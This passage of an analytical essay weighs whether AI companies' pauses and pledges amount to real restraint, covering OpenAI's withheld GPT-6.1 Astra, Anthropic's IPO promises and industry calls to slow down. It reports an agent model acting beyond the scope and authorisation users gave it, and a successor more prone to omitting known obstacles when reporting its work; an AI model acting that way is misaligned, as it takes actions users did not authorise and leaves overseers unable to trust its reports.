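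Danger is the best explanation for the pauses, because each followed a specific incident and lasted about as long as the repairs. Politics probably contributed, since the companies were under growing scrutiny and expected more if they did nothing. Lost value does not explain them. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests it still wanted that research, and by November it was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

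This gives some support to the restraint-despite-value view, but the restraint was modest. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the 11-day pause, so it gave up only a little time. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, which 11 days hardly affects, although the delay matters more against a close American competitor like Anthropic.

#### The model that OpenAI did not release

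OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. This was both a safety problem and a product defect, since customers do not want an agent that does things they have not authorised. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale as a good substitute, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out a few weeks after it. The net value of releasing 6.1 Astra was therefore much lower than the value of frontier AI as a whole, and may have been negative.

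Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement arrived nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's initial public offering. OpenAI had reportedly kept the base model underlying 6.1, so it did not have to start again. It gave up one version and some weeks of sales, but it has not promised to forgo any capability.

GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly safer, either. In OpenAI's own tests it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of whether a model does what its makers intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one thing OpenAI had wanted to improve. The company may have fixed the faults of 6.1, but the public cannot compare the two models because 6.1 never went on sale.

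#### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and convenience, whereas slowing down could mean losing customers, so the companies accepted the measure that required the least sacrifice if their rivals did not join them.

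The calls for coordination came from companies whose products were selling faster than ever. They may have been sincere, because a company that fears the race can still lose by being the only one to leave it. This is the usual reason for wanting an agreement, so a statement in favour of slowing down is weak evidence of what a company would do by itself. The public campaign had asked for much more, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

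OpenAI's ban on internet access during training is the most lasting restraint so far. The company intends to keep the ban until it has adequate safeguards, and has set no date for lifting it. OpenAI is giving up something useful, because the ban makes it harder to train models for work that requires the internet. But the company can reverse the decision at any time, and it has not given up the models themselves.

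Amodei made a broader promise when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not yield to business or political pressure. Its founders can keep this promise more easily than most managers of a listed company, because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters. But Anthropic must also pay about $70 billion in computing commitments within a year, which is most of its annual revenue at the current rate of sales. It could probably get through a short pause by selling its existing models, but during a long one customers could move to OpenAI while its computing bills continued.
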